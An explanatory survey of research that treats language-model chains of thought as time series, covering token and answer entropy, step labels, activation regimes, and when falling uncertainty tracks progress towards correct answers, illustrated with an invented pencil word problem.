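# Temporal patterns in chains of thought and what they reveal about a model's reasoning

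## How a chain of thought becomes a time series

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Developers now train many models to write long ones, and researchers have begun to treat these texts as time series by measuring something at successive points in the text and studying how the values change. They hope to learn how a model arrives at its answer, which neither the answer nor the wording of the text reliably shows.

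A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, then appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. When the program draws at random, two runs on the same question can diverge at any token and end in different answers.

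A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it answers. The training usually rewards a correct final answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training does not reward valid steps, so a trace can contain errors, detours and sentences that contribute nothing. Traces are long. OpenAI's documentation for its reasoning models gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models on the same 100 mathematics problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9,250 tokens per response, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 690.

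### Entropy

Two of the series below use entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is the negative of the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm: H = −Σ p log p. The result is in nats, or in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first contributes about 0.03 nats to the entropy and each of the others about 0.046, for a total of about 0.17. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the contributions are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is about 1.28 nats, close to the maximum for four options, log 4 ≈ 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy converts it to a count of options, about 1.2 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues,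 2026) uses this count to measure how many answers are still in contention at a given point of a trace.

### Four series from one trace

In an invented example, Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 8 pencils away, and shares the rest equally among 4 friends. How many does each friend get? The right answer is 7, but a solver who forgets the 8 pencils she gives away gets 9. The table shows a ten-step trace with made-up but consistent values. Entropies are in nats, and the two coordinates in the last column stand for a much longer list of numbers.

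| Step | Text | Token entropy | Chance of 7 / 9 / other | Answer entropy | Label | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mia has 3 boxes of 12 pencils. | 0.21 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.90 | Read | (−1.1, 0.2) |
| 2 | I'll find the total, then divide by 4. | 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.95 | Plan | (−0.9, 0.3) |
| 3 | 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. | 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.86 | Implement | (0.8, −0.1) |
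| 4 | 36 ÷ 4 = 9. | 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.90 / 0 | 0.33 | Implement | (1.0, 0.0) |
| 5 | Wait, did Mia keep all 36? | 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.40 / 0 | 0.67 | Monitor | (0.1, 1.2) |
| 6 | She gave 8 away before sharing. | 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.10 / 0 | 0.33 | Read | (−0.1, 1.0) |
| 7 | 36 − 8 = 28 pencils are left. | 0.08 | 0.97 / 0.03 / 0 | 0.13 | Implement | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 8 | 28 ÷ 4 = 7. | 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.01 / 0 | 0.06 | Implement | (1.1, −0.1) |
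| 9 | Check: 4 × 7 + 8 = 36. | 0.38 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | Verify | (0.2, 0.9) |
| 10 | So each friend gets 7 pencils. | 0.33 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | Answer | (0.0, 1.1) |

A step here is a sentence, but studies divide traces differently. *ETR* (2026) splits them at blank lines, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measure every 16 tokens, and Grünefeld and colleagues measure at every token. The entropy of a step also has two meanings. *ETR* computes it from one next-token distribution per step, while *InfoDensity* (2026) averages over all the tokens in the step, as the table does. So a slope or a peak in one study may not mean the same thing in another.

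**Token entropy** is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. Computing it requires access to those probabilities, but the model already calculates them to generate text, so the series needs no additional inference computation (*ERR+*, 2026). *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that uncertainty between equally good phrasings raises token entropy just as uncertainty about the answer does. For example, suppose that at the start of step 10, when the arithmetic is over, the model gives "So" and "Therefore" a probability of 0.5 each. The token entropy is log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is four times the value in the first worked case above, even though every continuation ends in 7. Only a minority of tokens have high entropy, and *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than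 one in ten of these served to plan the solution, while most reflected variation in wording.

Low token entropy can also mislead. Step 4, which contains the mistake, has one of the lowest values in the table. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.922 bits over the answers. The two measurements probably used different settings, because a token with a probability near 1 would appear in almost every sample drawn under the same settings. The example illustrates how much the two measures can differ, but not how often they do.

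**Answer entropy** avoids the wording problem because it is computed from the answer distribution, which is the probability of each possible final answer given the trace so far. Models don't output this distribution directly, so researchers estimate it by resampling. They stop the trace at a chosen point, have the model finish it many times, and count the answers. This requires a model that can continue from text the researcher supplies. It also requires random sampling, because a model that always picks its most likely token would produce the same continuation every time.

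It also takes a lot of computation. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues need about *N*(*K*/*s* + 1) continuations for a trace of *K* tokens, where *N* is the number of continuations at each point and *s* is the number of tokens between points. They set both *N* and *s* to 16 and capped traces at 600 tokens, so the longest trace needs 624 continuations. Continuations from early points cover nearly the whole trace, so the number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. A 600-token trace requires some 185,000 generated tokens, and one as long as DeepSeek-R1's average requires about 43 million. The estimate at each point is still imprecise. If an answer's true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125, so a move from 0.45 to 0.60 between two points could easily be noise.

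A forced answer is a substitute that takes less compute. Researchers obtain it by cutting the trace short and prompting the model to answer at once. Grünefeld and colleagues did this to traces that ran past 2,048 tokens, inserting the marker that closes the thinking section and allowing 512 more tokens. Some studies use the token entropy of a forced answer as answer entropy. However, a forced answer doesn't show what the model might conclude if it kept reasoning. After step 4, a forced answer would almost certainly be 9, but if the trace may continue, one run in ten still reaches 7 because the model sometimes goes back to the 8 pencils.

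The entropy of the answer distribution doesn't show which answer is likely. Steps 4 and 6 both have an answer entropy of 0.33 nats, although the likely answer is 9 at step 4 and 7 at step 6. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use the same pair of distributions, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), to prove that a series of entropies cannot identify the series of distributions it was computed from. The answer distribution is the better record when a study can obtain it, since researchers can compute the entropy from it.

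**Step labels** need only the text. A person or a model reads each sentence and names the activity in it. The labels in the table come from Li and colleagues, who took seven categories from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld's studies of people solving problems aloud (Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore, Verify and Monitor) and added an eighth, Answer. The labelling is the laborious part. Li and colleagues labelled 7,067 sentences by hand, tested four language models against those labels, and then used GPT-5, which agreed with the human labels on about 86 per cent of sentences, to label a corpus of 410,991. At that rate, about one label in seven would differ from a human's. These differences matter little for the overall share of each activity, but they matter more for claims about which activity follows which, because each such claim depends on two labels.

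**Internal activations** are the numbers a model computes while turning text into next-token probabilities. At every token, each layer produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of these numbers. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) keep one vector per sentence, taken at its last token from a single layer, and compress it to a few dimensions before looking for patterns. Recording activations requires access to the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, but it takes little compute because a single pass of the finished trace through the model yields all of them. Most of the work is in compressing the activations and then fitting a statistical model to them, and these steps are also the most open to dispute.

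Outsiders can obtain almost none of this for the best-known commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic provide summaries in place of the raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model writes the summary. From Claude 4.6 onwards, the interface also rejects requests in which the user writes the opening of the model's answer, so the obvious way to continue a trace from a chosen point is unavailable. In mid-2025 Microsoft listed token log-probabilities as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosted. Outsiders can still see the final response, but it is a poor substitute for the trace. When Li and colleagues labelled the visible responses of closed reasoning models, the mix of activities looked much more like that of ordinary models than like that of reasoning models with open traces. Nearly all the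 research therefore uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and mostly small ones, with half a billion to about 34 billion parameters.

### Three meanings of "inference state"

Papers in this field often use the term "state" for the condition a model is in while it reasons, but the term doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues treat the state as the current distribution over answers, which shows which answer the trace is heading toward. At step 6 of the example, the answer 7 has probability 0.90 and the answer 9 has probability 0.10.

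Studies that label steps name each one after the activity its text describes, such as reading or checking. Step 6, for example, is labeled Read. The label depends only on the wording. Step 9 is labeled Verify because it contains a check, and it would get the same label even if the check didn't affect what the model did next.

The third sense applies to the activations. Harrasse and colleagues define a regime as a hidden state that persists over several steps, governs how the activations change, and affects them enough for a statistical method to recover it. In their model, the compressed vector *z* moves from one step to the next by a linear rule with some noise, *z*(next) = *Az* + *b* + noise, and each regime has its own *A* and *b*. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) had already described sentence-level activations in a similar way. In the table, the moves into steps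 3, 4, 7 and 8 all end near (1, 0), and the moves into steps 5, 6, 9 and 10 end near (0, 1), so one rule could cover each group. Ten points are too few to fit such a model, and Harrasse and colleagues used thousands of traces.

The labels, activations and likely answers need not follow the same pattern. Steps 1 and 6 share a label but have quite different activations. Steps 4 and 8 share a label and have nearly the same activations, but their likely answers differ. Experiments are needed to show whether the three follow the same pattern in real models, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the others.

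### Prediction, description and cause

Many studies measure how well a series predicts whether the final answer will be correct, usually with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct traces have mean token entropies of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, two incorrect ones have 0.30 and 0.50, and the score ranks traces with lower entropy higher. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, all except 0.40 and 0.30, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

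Grünefeld and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.8 at best with five models of up to 8 billion parameters. This does not mean that 80 per cent of the verdicts are right, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. If 10 traces in 100 are wrong, a score of that quality can typically catch 7 of them while wrongly flagging more than 20 correct ones.

Predicting errors with a score also doesn't explain why the score works. Hard problems produce both more hesitation and more mistakes, so entropy could predict errors across a set of problems while showing nothing about a particular trace except how hard its question was. Describing the model's state is a separate task from predicting errors. An accurate answer distribution at step 4 shows that the model would now probably finish with 9, whether or not that helps to rank traces, but not what in the first four steps made 9 likely.

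To show a cause, researchers have to change something and compare the results. In the example, they could replace "Wait, did Mia keep all 36?" with a neutral sentence, resample from there, and see whether 9 becomes the most common answer. The replacement should be about as long as the original, since extra tokens also give the model extra computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) separates the content of the visible text, the path of the internal states, and the amount of computation, which many experiments alter together. It gives most weight to interventions that hold computation equal, and treats performance gains and probe readings as only suggestive. Probes are small classifiers trained to find a property, such as the coming answer, in the activations, and they can find information that the model never uses.

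A test that a paper calls causal may not be evidence about cause. In one of their causal interventions, Harrasse and colleagues shuffle the regime labels and measure how much worse their fitted equations then predict the activations. This changes only which of the fitted equations applies at each step and leaves the language model untouched, so it supports the regimes as a description. Their other intervention bears on cause, because it transplants the fitted dynamics into a second model and checks whether that model solves more problems.

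## Theory: when falling uncertainty means progress towards the right answer

In the pencil example, answer entropy drops to 0.33 nats twice, at step 4 because of a mistake and at step 6 because of its correction. Researchers still use falling entropy as a sign that a trace is moving towards the right answer, and it often is one. The theory below covers when we should expect this and how it depends on a model's training.

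### Certainty and correctness

Gonzàlez I Català, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, define one quantity for each of the two. The first is the drop in answer entropy at step *k*:

δ(*k*) = H(*k* − 1) − H(*k*)

The second is the gain in the log-probability of the valid answers:

Δ*(*k*) = log p(valid answers after step *k*) − log p(valid answers after step *k* − 1)

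At step 4 of the example, δ is 0.53 and Δ* is log(0.10/0.45), or −1.50. At step 6, δ is 0.35 and Δ* is 0.41. The most useful step is step 5, where the model writes "Wait, did Mia keep all 36?" and the probability of 7 rises from 0.10 to 0.60. Δ* is 1.79 at that step, but δ is −0.35 because the entropy rises.

A positive δ doesn't imply a positive Δ*, even on average. In the paper's counterexample, two answers start with a probability of 0.5 each, and the model writes one of two equally likely tokens. One token moves the right answer to 0.9 and the other moves it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats either way, but the right answer's log-probability changes by 0.59 after the first token and by −1.61 after the second, an average of −0.51. Real traces can behave like this too. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found no significant correlation between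 a trace's total entropy drop and the correctness of its answer, partly because some wrong traces converge quickly.

The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption connects falling uncertainty to progress towards the right answer. It holds if, among steps that lower the answer entropy, the expected gain for the valid answers is positive: E[Δ* | δ > 0] > 0. The assumption concerns averages, so no single trace can confirm or refute it. In the pencil trace, the gains at the six entropy-lowering steps add up to about −1.0, although the trace ends with the right answer.

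The assumption is harder to satisfy than it may look. When researchers estimate answer distributions by resampling, an answer's probability at one point is the average of its probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to write that token. So the right answer's probability stays the same on average, however good the model is. Because a fall in probability lowers the logarithm more than an equal rise increases it, the average of Δ* over all possible next tokens is zero or negative. The assumption can therefore hold only if the right answer loses probability mainly on steps that don't lower the entropy.

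Falling uncertainty can mean progress towards the right answer when a model already leans that way. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.7. That probability then rises to 0.9 with a chance of 0.6 or falls to 0.4 with a chance of 0.4, so its average is still 0.7. Entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.33 nats in the first case and rises to 0.67 in the second, so in this example entropy falls only when the right answer becomes more likely.

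*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves, however, that the average chance of finishing correctly cannot fall along traces selected because they finished correctly. In the two-token counterexample, nine in ten of the correct runs passed through the good token, so their average probability of success rises from 0.5 to 0.82, even though the model picked that token by chance. A rising curve for correct traces is therefore partly a result of the selection, and is weak evidence by itself that the steps were informative.

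### What next-token training guarantees

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. Its average loss equals H(*r*) + KL(*r* ‖ *p*), where *r* is the distribution of the text, *p* is the model's distribution, and H(*r*) is the entropy of *r*. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *p* is from *r* and is zero only when they match. Training can't change H(*r*), so lowering the loss brings the model's distribution closer to that of the text. For worked solutions, the divergence is the sum of one part for the reasoning and another for the answer given the reasoning. Neither part can be negative, so both are small when the total is small.

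Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use this to prove that a model can learn to produce informative steps from its training text. Suppose that, in the text, reading the first part of a solution lowers the entropy of the final answer by ε on average, which is the mutual information between the two. If the model's distribution is close enough to that of the text, the mutual information between the first part and the answer in the model's own solutions is at least ε/2.

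However, "close enough" is a very strict condition. The proof's bound on the change in entropy includes the logarithm of the number of possible texts. For 600 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that logarithm is about 6,900, and the bound stays below 0.1 nats only if the divergence for the whole text is less than a billionth of a nat. No real model is likely to come near that. The bound describes the worst case, so a model may well absorb the information at a much larger divergence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

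Even a perfect match to the training text would guarantee only that the steps are informative about the answer the text reaches, which may be wrong. Suppose 60 of every 100 solutions to the pencil problem in the training text forget the 8 pencils. Then "36 ÷ 4" strongly predicts that the solution will end in 9. A model that matched this text exactly would grow steadily more certain as it wrote, and would finish with the wrong answer, 9, in 60 per cent of its runs. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore attribute the link between falling uncertainty and correctness to later training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions with correct answers ties the steps to those answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct results can do the same.

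Another line of theory gives next-token training somewhat more credit. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) study calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They sample many responses to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 70 per cent of the questions on which its confidence is 70 per cent.

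They argue that a miscalibrated model would have an easy way to lower its loss. If it were 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent, it could take some probability away from its favoured answers. Pretraining should make that change, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is available, but they have only partial proofs that pretraining makes these improvements.

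This condition is plausible for a base model (one trained only to predict text) that answers directly. It is much less plausible when the answer depends on a calculation the model has yet to write out. The experiments supported this across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, while chain-of-thought responses and instruction-tuned models, which developers train further on example responses to requests, were not. If calibration had held at every point of a trace, an average rise in confidence would have meant an equal average rise in accuracy. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee this for chains of thought, where the guarantee would be most useful for studies of entropy.

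### Tests on open-weight models

The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is difficult to test directly, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues test a consequence of it. At points along each trace, they use 16 continuations to estimate the answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer, −log p(correct answer). They then compute the correlation between the two. A coefficient near 1 means the correct answer gains probability as the entropy falls. A negative coefficient means the model tends to move away from the correct answer as it becomes more certain. The coefficient for the pencil trace is about 0.36. Without step 4 it would be 0.96, so one confident mistake can change it a great deal.

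The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covered eleven models and three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), SVAMP (simpler arithmetic problems with varied wording) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions). It included four pairs of models that differ in one stage of training.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
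| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Base | −0.53 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Base | −0.36 | 0.42 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction-tuned | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

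Instruction tuning raised the coefficient in eight of the nine comparisons between a base model and its tuned version. The evidence that reinforcement learning raises it is weaker. In the Olmo pair, the coefficient fell on all three benchmarks after reinforcement learning, although the paper describes models trained this way as close to perfect alignment.

The October revision covers sixteen models of 1.5 to 34 billion parameters and adds MATH, a set of competition problems. Larger models in a family generally had higher coefficients, and the link between entropy and correctness was weaker on problems too hard for the model. All the traces stopped at 600 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about traces of many thousands of tokens, which reasoning models often write.

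Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. On a question with two possible answers, any gain in the correct answer's probability lowers both the entropy and the surprisal if that answer already has more than half the probability, but below half, a gain lowers the surprisal and raises the entropy. The coefficient thus depends heavily on whether the correct answer is already ahead. A model will tend to score higher when it solves more problems and lower when the problems are beyond its ability, even if its individual steps are equally informative. Comparing models at equal accuracy would help to separate the effect of accuracy from that of more informative steps.

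Two further experiments test other explanations. In one, the researchers shuffled the tokens of each partial trace on 100 GSM8K problems and re-estimated the answer distributions. The coefficient fell from 0.74 to about zero for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and from 0.80 to 0.02 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Since shuffling preserves length, the number of tokens alone can't explain the original coefficients. But shuffled text is unlike anything the models normally continue, so we can't tell from this test which part of the structure matters.

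In the other experiment, the researchers intervened on training. They took the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had a negative coefficient on GSM8K, and fine-tuned it on the benchmark's worked solutions for three passes through the training set. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They measured the coefficient on the test problems every 25 training steps. It rose steadily and stayed positive once it had crossed zero.

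This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, which may differ in many ways besides the training stage. It shows that fine-tuning on correct worked solutions can produce the alignment in this model. However, this fine-tuning also teaches the model to solve more problems and to write answers in the expected format, and either could raise the coefficient. Fine-tuning a second model on solutions in the same format but with wrong answers would have shown how much of the rise depends on correctness.

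Later training can strengthen the link between falling entropy and progress towards the right answer while also harming calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1. Suppose a model ends nearly every trace 99 per cent certain and is right 80 per cent of the time. It is overconfident, but in most of its traces the entropy falls as the correct answer gains probability. The direction of the entropy can therefore be a useful sign even when the model's level of confidence is misleading.

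### What a series of entropies leaves out

Even if falling entropy reliably accompanied progress, the entropies would not show how the model reached its answer, because different series of answer distributions can have the same entropies. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, September 2026) calls such a series an answer-distribution trajectory and studies what information it adds to the entropies and the final answer.

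A run's entropies and final answer don't always show whether the most likely answer changed along the way. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. In one run, the probability of A is 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.9. In another, it is 0.7, then 0.5, then 0.9. Both runs have entropies of 0.61, 0.69 and 0.33 and end with A, but only the first switched from B to A.

The paper summarises a trajectory with seven measures of four aspects: exploration, revision, motion and commitment. The motion measures use the total variation distance between successive distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With two answers, this is the size of the change in either answer's probability.

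| Aspect | Measure | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Average number of answers in contention (*e* to the power of the entropy) | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Revision | Switches: changes in which answer or answers lead | 2 | 2 |
| Revision | Returns: times an answer regains a lead it had lost | 0 | 0 |
| Motion | Path length: sum of the distances between successive distributions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
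| Motion | Evenness: squared path length ÷ (number of moves × sum of squared distances) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Motion | Directness: distance from first to last distribution ÷ path length | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Commitment | Point after which one answer always has at least 0.8, as a share of the trace | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only directness separates the runs. The switch count is meant to detect a change of mind, but it doesn't separate them because the paper treats tied answers as joint leaders. The second run goes from A to a tie and back to A, which counts as two switches. Ties are common in practice. If two answers are equally likely, 16 continuations split eight to eight about one time in five.

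The paper also sorts traces into eight types, according to when the correct answer leads. In four of them, the trace ends with the correct answer. In a *stable success*, the correct answer leads throughout. In a *rescue*, it doesn't lead at the start but does at the end. In a *detour success*, it leads at the start and the end but loses the lead in between. In a *fragile success*, it isn't leading at the end, but sampling happens to produce it.

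The other four types cover traces that end in a wrong answer. In a *never discovered* trace, the correct answer never leads. In an *escape*, it leads at the start but not at the end. In a *failed rescue*, it takes the lead partway through and then loses it. In a *stochastic miss*, it leads at the end, but the model happens to give another answer.

If A is correct, the first run above is a rescue and the second is a stable success, so the types distinguish two runs that the switch count does not. The pencil trace is a detour success because 7 leads at first, 9 leads at steps 3 and 4, and 7 leads again at step 5.

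### How much traces with similar entropies differ

To measure how often different trajectories have similar entropies in real models, the researchers compared traces by different models on the same question, using sixteen models and the four benchmarks of the October revision. They rescaled each trace to a common length and calculated the root-mean-square gap between the two entropy series at 101 points. They counted two series as similar if the gap was at most 0.20 nats, which is 12 per cent of the largest gap they found.

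Even in these similar pairs, the two traces could differ in which answer was leading, whether the correct answer was leading, and which of the eight types they belonged to. The comparison of types included only traces with the same outcome, so differences in type don't simply reflect differences between right and wrong answers. Models with similar accuracy also had quite different mixtures of types. Some of the differences between paired traces must come from sampling noise, because a few continuations can change which answer leads when the top answers are close. Estimating each trajectory twice and comparing the two estimates would show how much.

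All seven measures varied more between traces by the same model on the same benchmark than between models or between benchmarks. This variation between traces made up about two thirds of the total variance in the number of answers in contention and in the point of commitment. So a model has no single characteristic way of reaching its answers, at least on these problems, and its average trajectory may describe any one trace poorly. The caution about noise applies here too, since errors in estimating a trajectory add to the differences between traces.

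Instruction tuning had the clearest effect on the averages. In six pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned versions were more accurate, had fewer answers in contention, switched answers less often, moved less at each step and committed earlier. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same direction, but less consistently. The paper calls these comparisons descriptive, because the models in a pair may differ in other ways.

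The researchers also compared the quarter of model–benchmark combinations with the highest accuracy for their benchmark with the quarter that had the shortest traces. The accurate group kept fewer answers in contention and committed earlier than average, while the short group did the reverse. The researchers conclude that different objectives favour different kinds of trajectory. But the short traces averaged 56 tokens and only 18.6 per cent accuracy, against 240 tokens and 78.8 per cent for the accurate group, so their wide spread of answers and late commitment probably reflect failure to solve the problems more than a way of reasoning suited to speed.

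## Uncertainty about the next token

Recording token entropy takes little enough compute to do for thousands of traces, but the values are hard to interpret because some spikes reflect only a choice of wording. It is also unclear how much information the order of the values adds beyond their average or maximum, and some of the measures below ignore order.

### A minority of uncertain tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded the entropy of more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B generated while solving problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which typically means the model gave one token a probability of about 0.999. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672 nats, roughly that of an even choice between two tokens. This top fifth therefore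 adds at least 0.134 nats to the average entropy per token, while the bottom half adds at most about 0.005. Within a trace, entropy is close to zero for most tokens, with scattered spikes.

The tokens with the highest average entropy are mostly words like "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which link one part of an argument to the next. Those with the lowest are often word endings or fragments of code and mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues expect the reasoning to branch at the high-entropy tokens, so they call them "forking tokens".

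They tested this idea by changing the temperature, a setting that divides the model's raw scores before the program converts them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even. Programs normally use one temperature for all tokens, but this experiment used one for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature of the high-entropy tokens hurt AIME scores much more than lowering that of the rest. Raising the temperature of the high-entropy tokens gave far better scores than raising that of the rest, which could make the model write nonsense.

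Part of this asymmetry follows from how temperature changes probabilities. If a token has a probability of 0.99 and its only rival has 0.01, halving the temperature raises the 0.99 to 0.9999, which hardly changes what the model writes. Doubling the temperature can have a much larger effect. If 1,000 unlikely tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally, the likeliest token's probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.24. The experiment shows that random variation is more useful where the next token is already uncertain, but it doesn't show which of these uncertain tokens determine the line of reasoning.

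Wang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning while updating them only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with updates on every token, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025. Updating only on the other four fifths worked much worse. This is also partly to be expected, because training has little effect on tokens that already have a probability near 1.

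### What the uncertain tokens decide

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* reports that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, but this share depends on how the researchers identified planning. They took phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20 per cent of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as a planning token. The list of phrases is not exhaustive, so the true share may be higher.

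Entropy and planning can be linked even if only a small share of high-entropy tokens serve planning. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, so a planning token was at least 1.7 times as likely as an average token to be in that group. Suppose 4 per cent of all tokens serve planning and 60 per cent of those have high entropy. High-entropy planning tokens would then make up 2.4 per cent of all tokens. Planning tokens would be only 8 per cent of the high-entropy group, though that is twice their share of all tokens.

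The count doesn't show what the other spikes are. An annotated trace in the same paper suggests that many may be variations in phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) gives an example where entropy is high because the model could write either "company" or "company's". This is a case study, so it doesn't show how common such choices are.

Pang and colleagues replace the entropy criterion with a test of whether a token affects the answer. They take the five highest-entropy tokens in a response, substitute each token's three most likely alternatives, and generate ten continuations from each substitution. A token counts as forking if more than half of the continuations from any one substitution end in a different answer. The test is a small-scale version of the resampling that researchers use to find forking points, with 150 continuations per response. It lacks a control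 because they never generate continuations from the original token, so a token that makes no difference could count as forking if the response's answer was already unstable.

In these experiments, the model judged whether two figures in a company's reports state the same fact. After training on human-written reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, the model's forking tokens were often words specific to the task, such as "different" and "annual". After reinforcement learning alone, they were more often connectives such as "but", "if" and "because". So the connectives that Wang and colleagues noticed can affect the answer, but which words affect it depends on the model's training.

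### Uncertainty trace profiles

Even if single spikes are ambiguous, the course of the whole series may still be informative. Grünefeld and colleagues compute three kinds of uncertainty at every token, summarise the series in an "uncertainty trace profile", and use that profile to predict whether the answer is correct.

Distributional uncertainty is the token entropy. Committal uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the token the model writes, and it peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. The two measures can rank two cases in opposite orders. If the written token has a probability of 0.95 and the other 49,999 tokens in the vocabulary share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.74 nats and the committal uncertainty is about 0.05. For an even choice between two tokens, the entropy is slightly lower, at 0.69 nats, but the committal uncertainty is 0.25.

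Epistemic uncertainty concerns how well the training data determine the prediction. A small change Δθ in the model's weights changes *p* by about ∇*p* · Δθ, where ∇*p* is the gradient, the list of rates at which *p* changes with each weight. If the weights are independent and equally uncertain, the variance of *p* is proportional to the gradient's squared length, ‖∇*p*‖², which Grünefeld and colleagues use as their estimate. This estimate is related to the committal measure. With two candidate tokens, ∇*p* equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between their raw scores, so the estimate is close to zero whenever *p* is near 0 or 1.

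They apply each measure to two targets, the next token and the model's final answer. For the final answer, they place the model's eventual answer directly after the partial trace and measure the uncertainty of that answer. This requires the finished response, so only the next-token series could be used to flag an error while the model is still writing.

Five features describe each series: its means over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a fitted straight line, and *r*², the share of the variation that the line explains. With three measures and two targets, this gives 30 numbers per trace. A straight line can miss a great deal. For the ten token entropies in the pencil example, the slope is −0.003 nats per step and *r*² is 0.002, although the answer entropy falls from 0.90 to zero.

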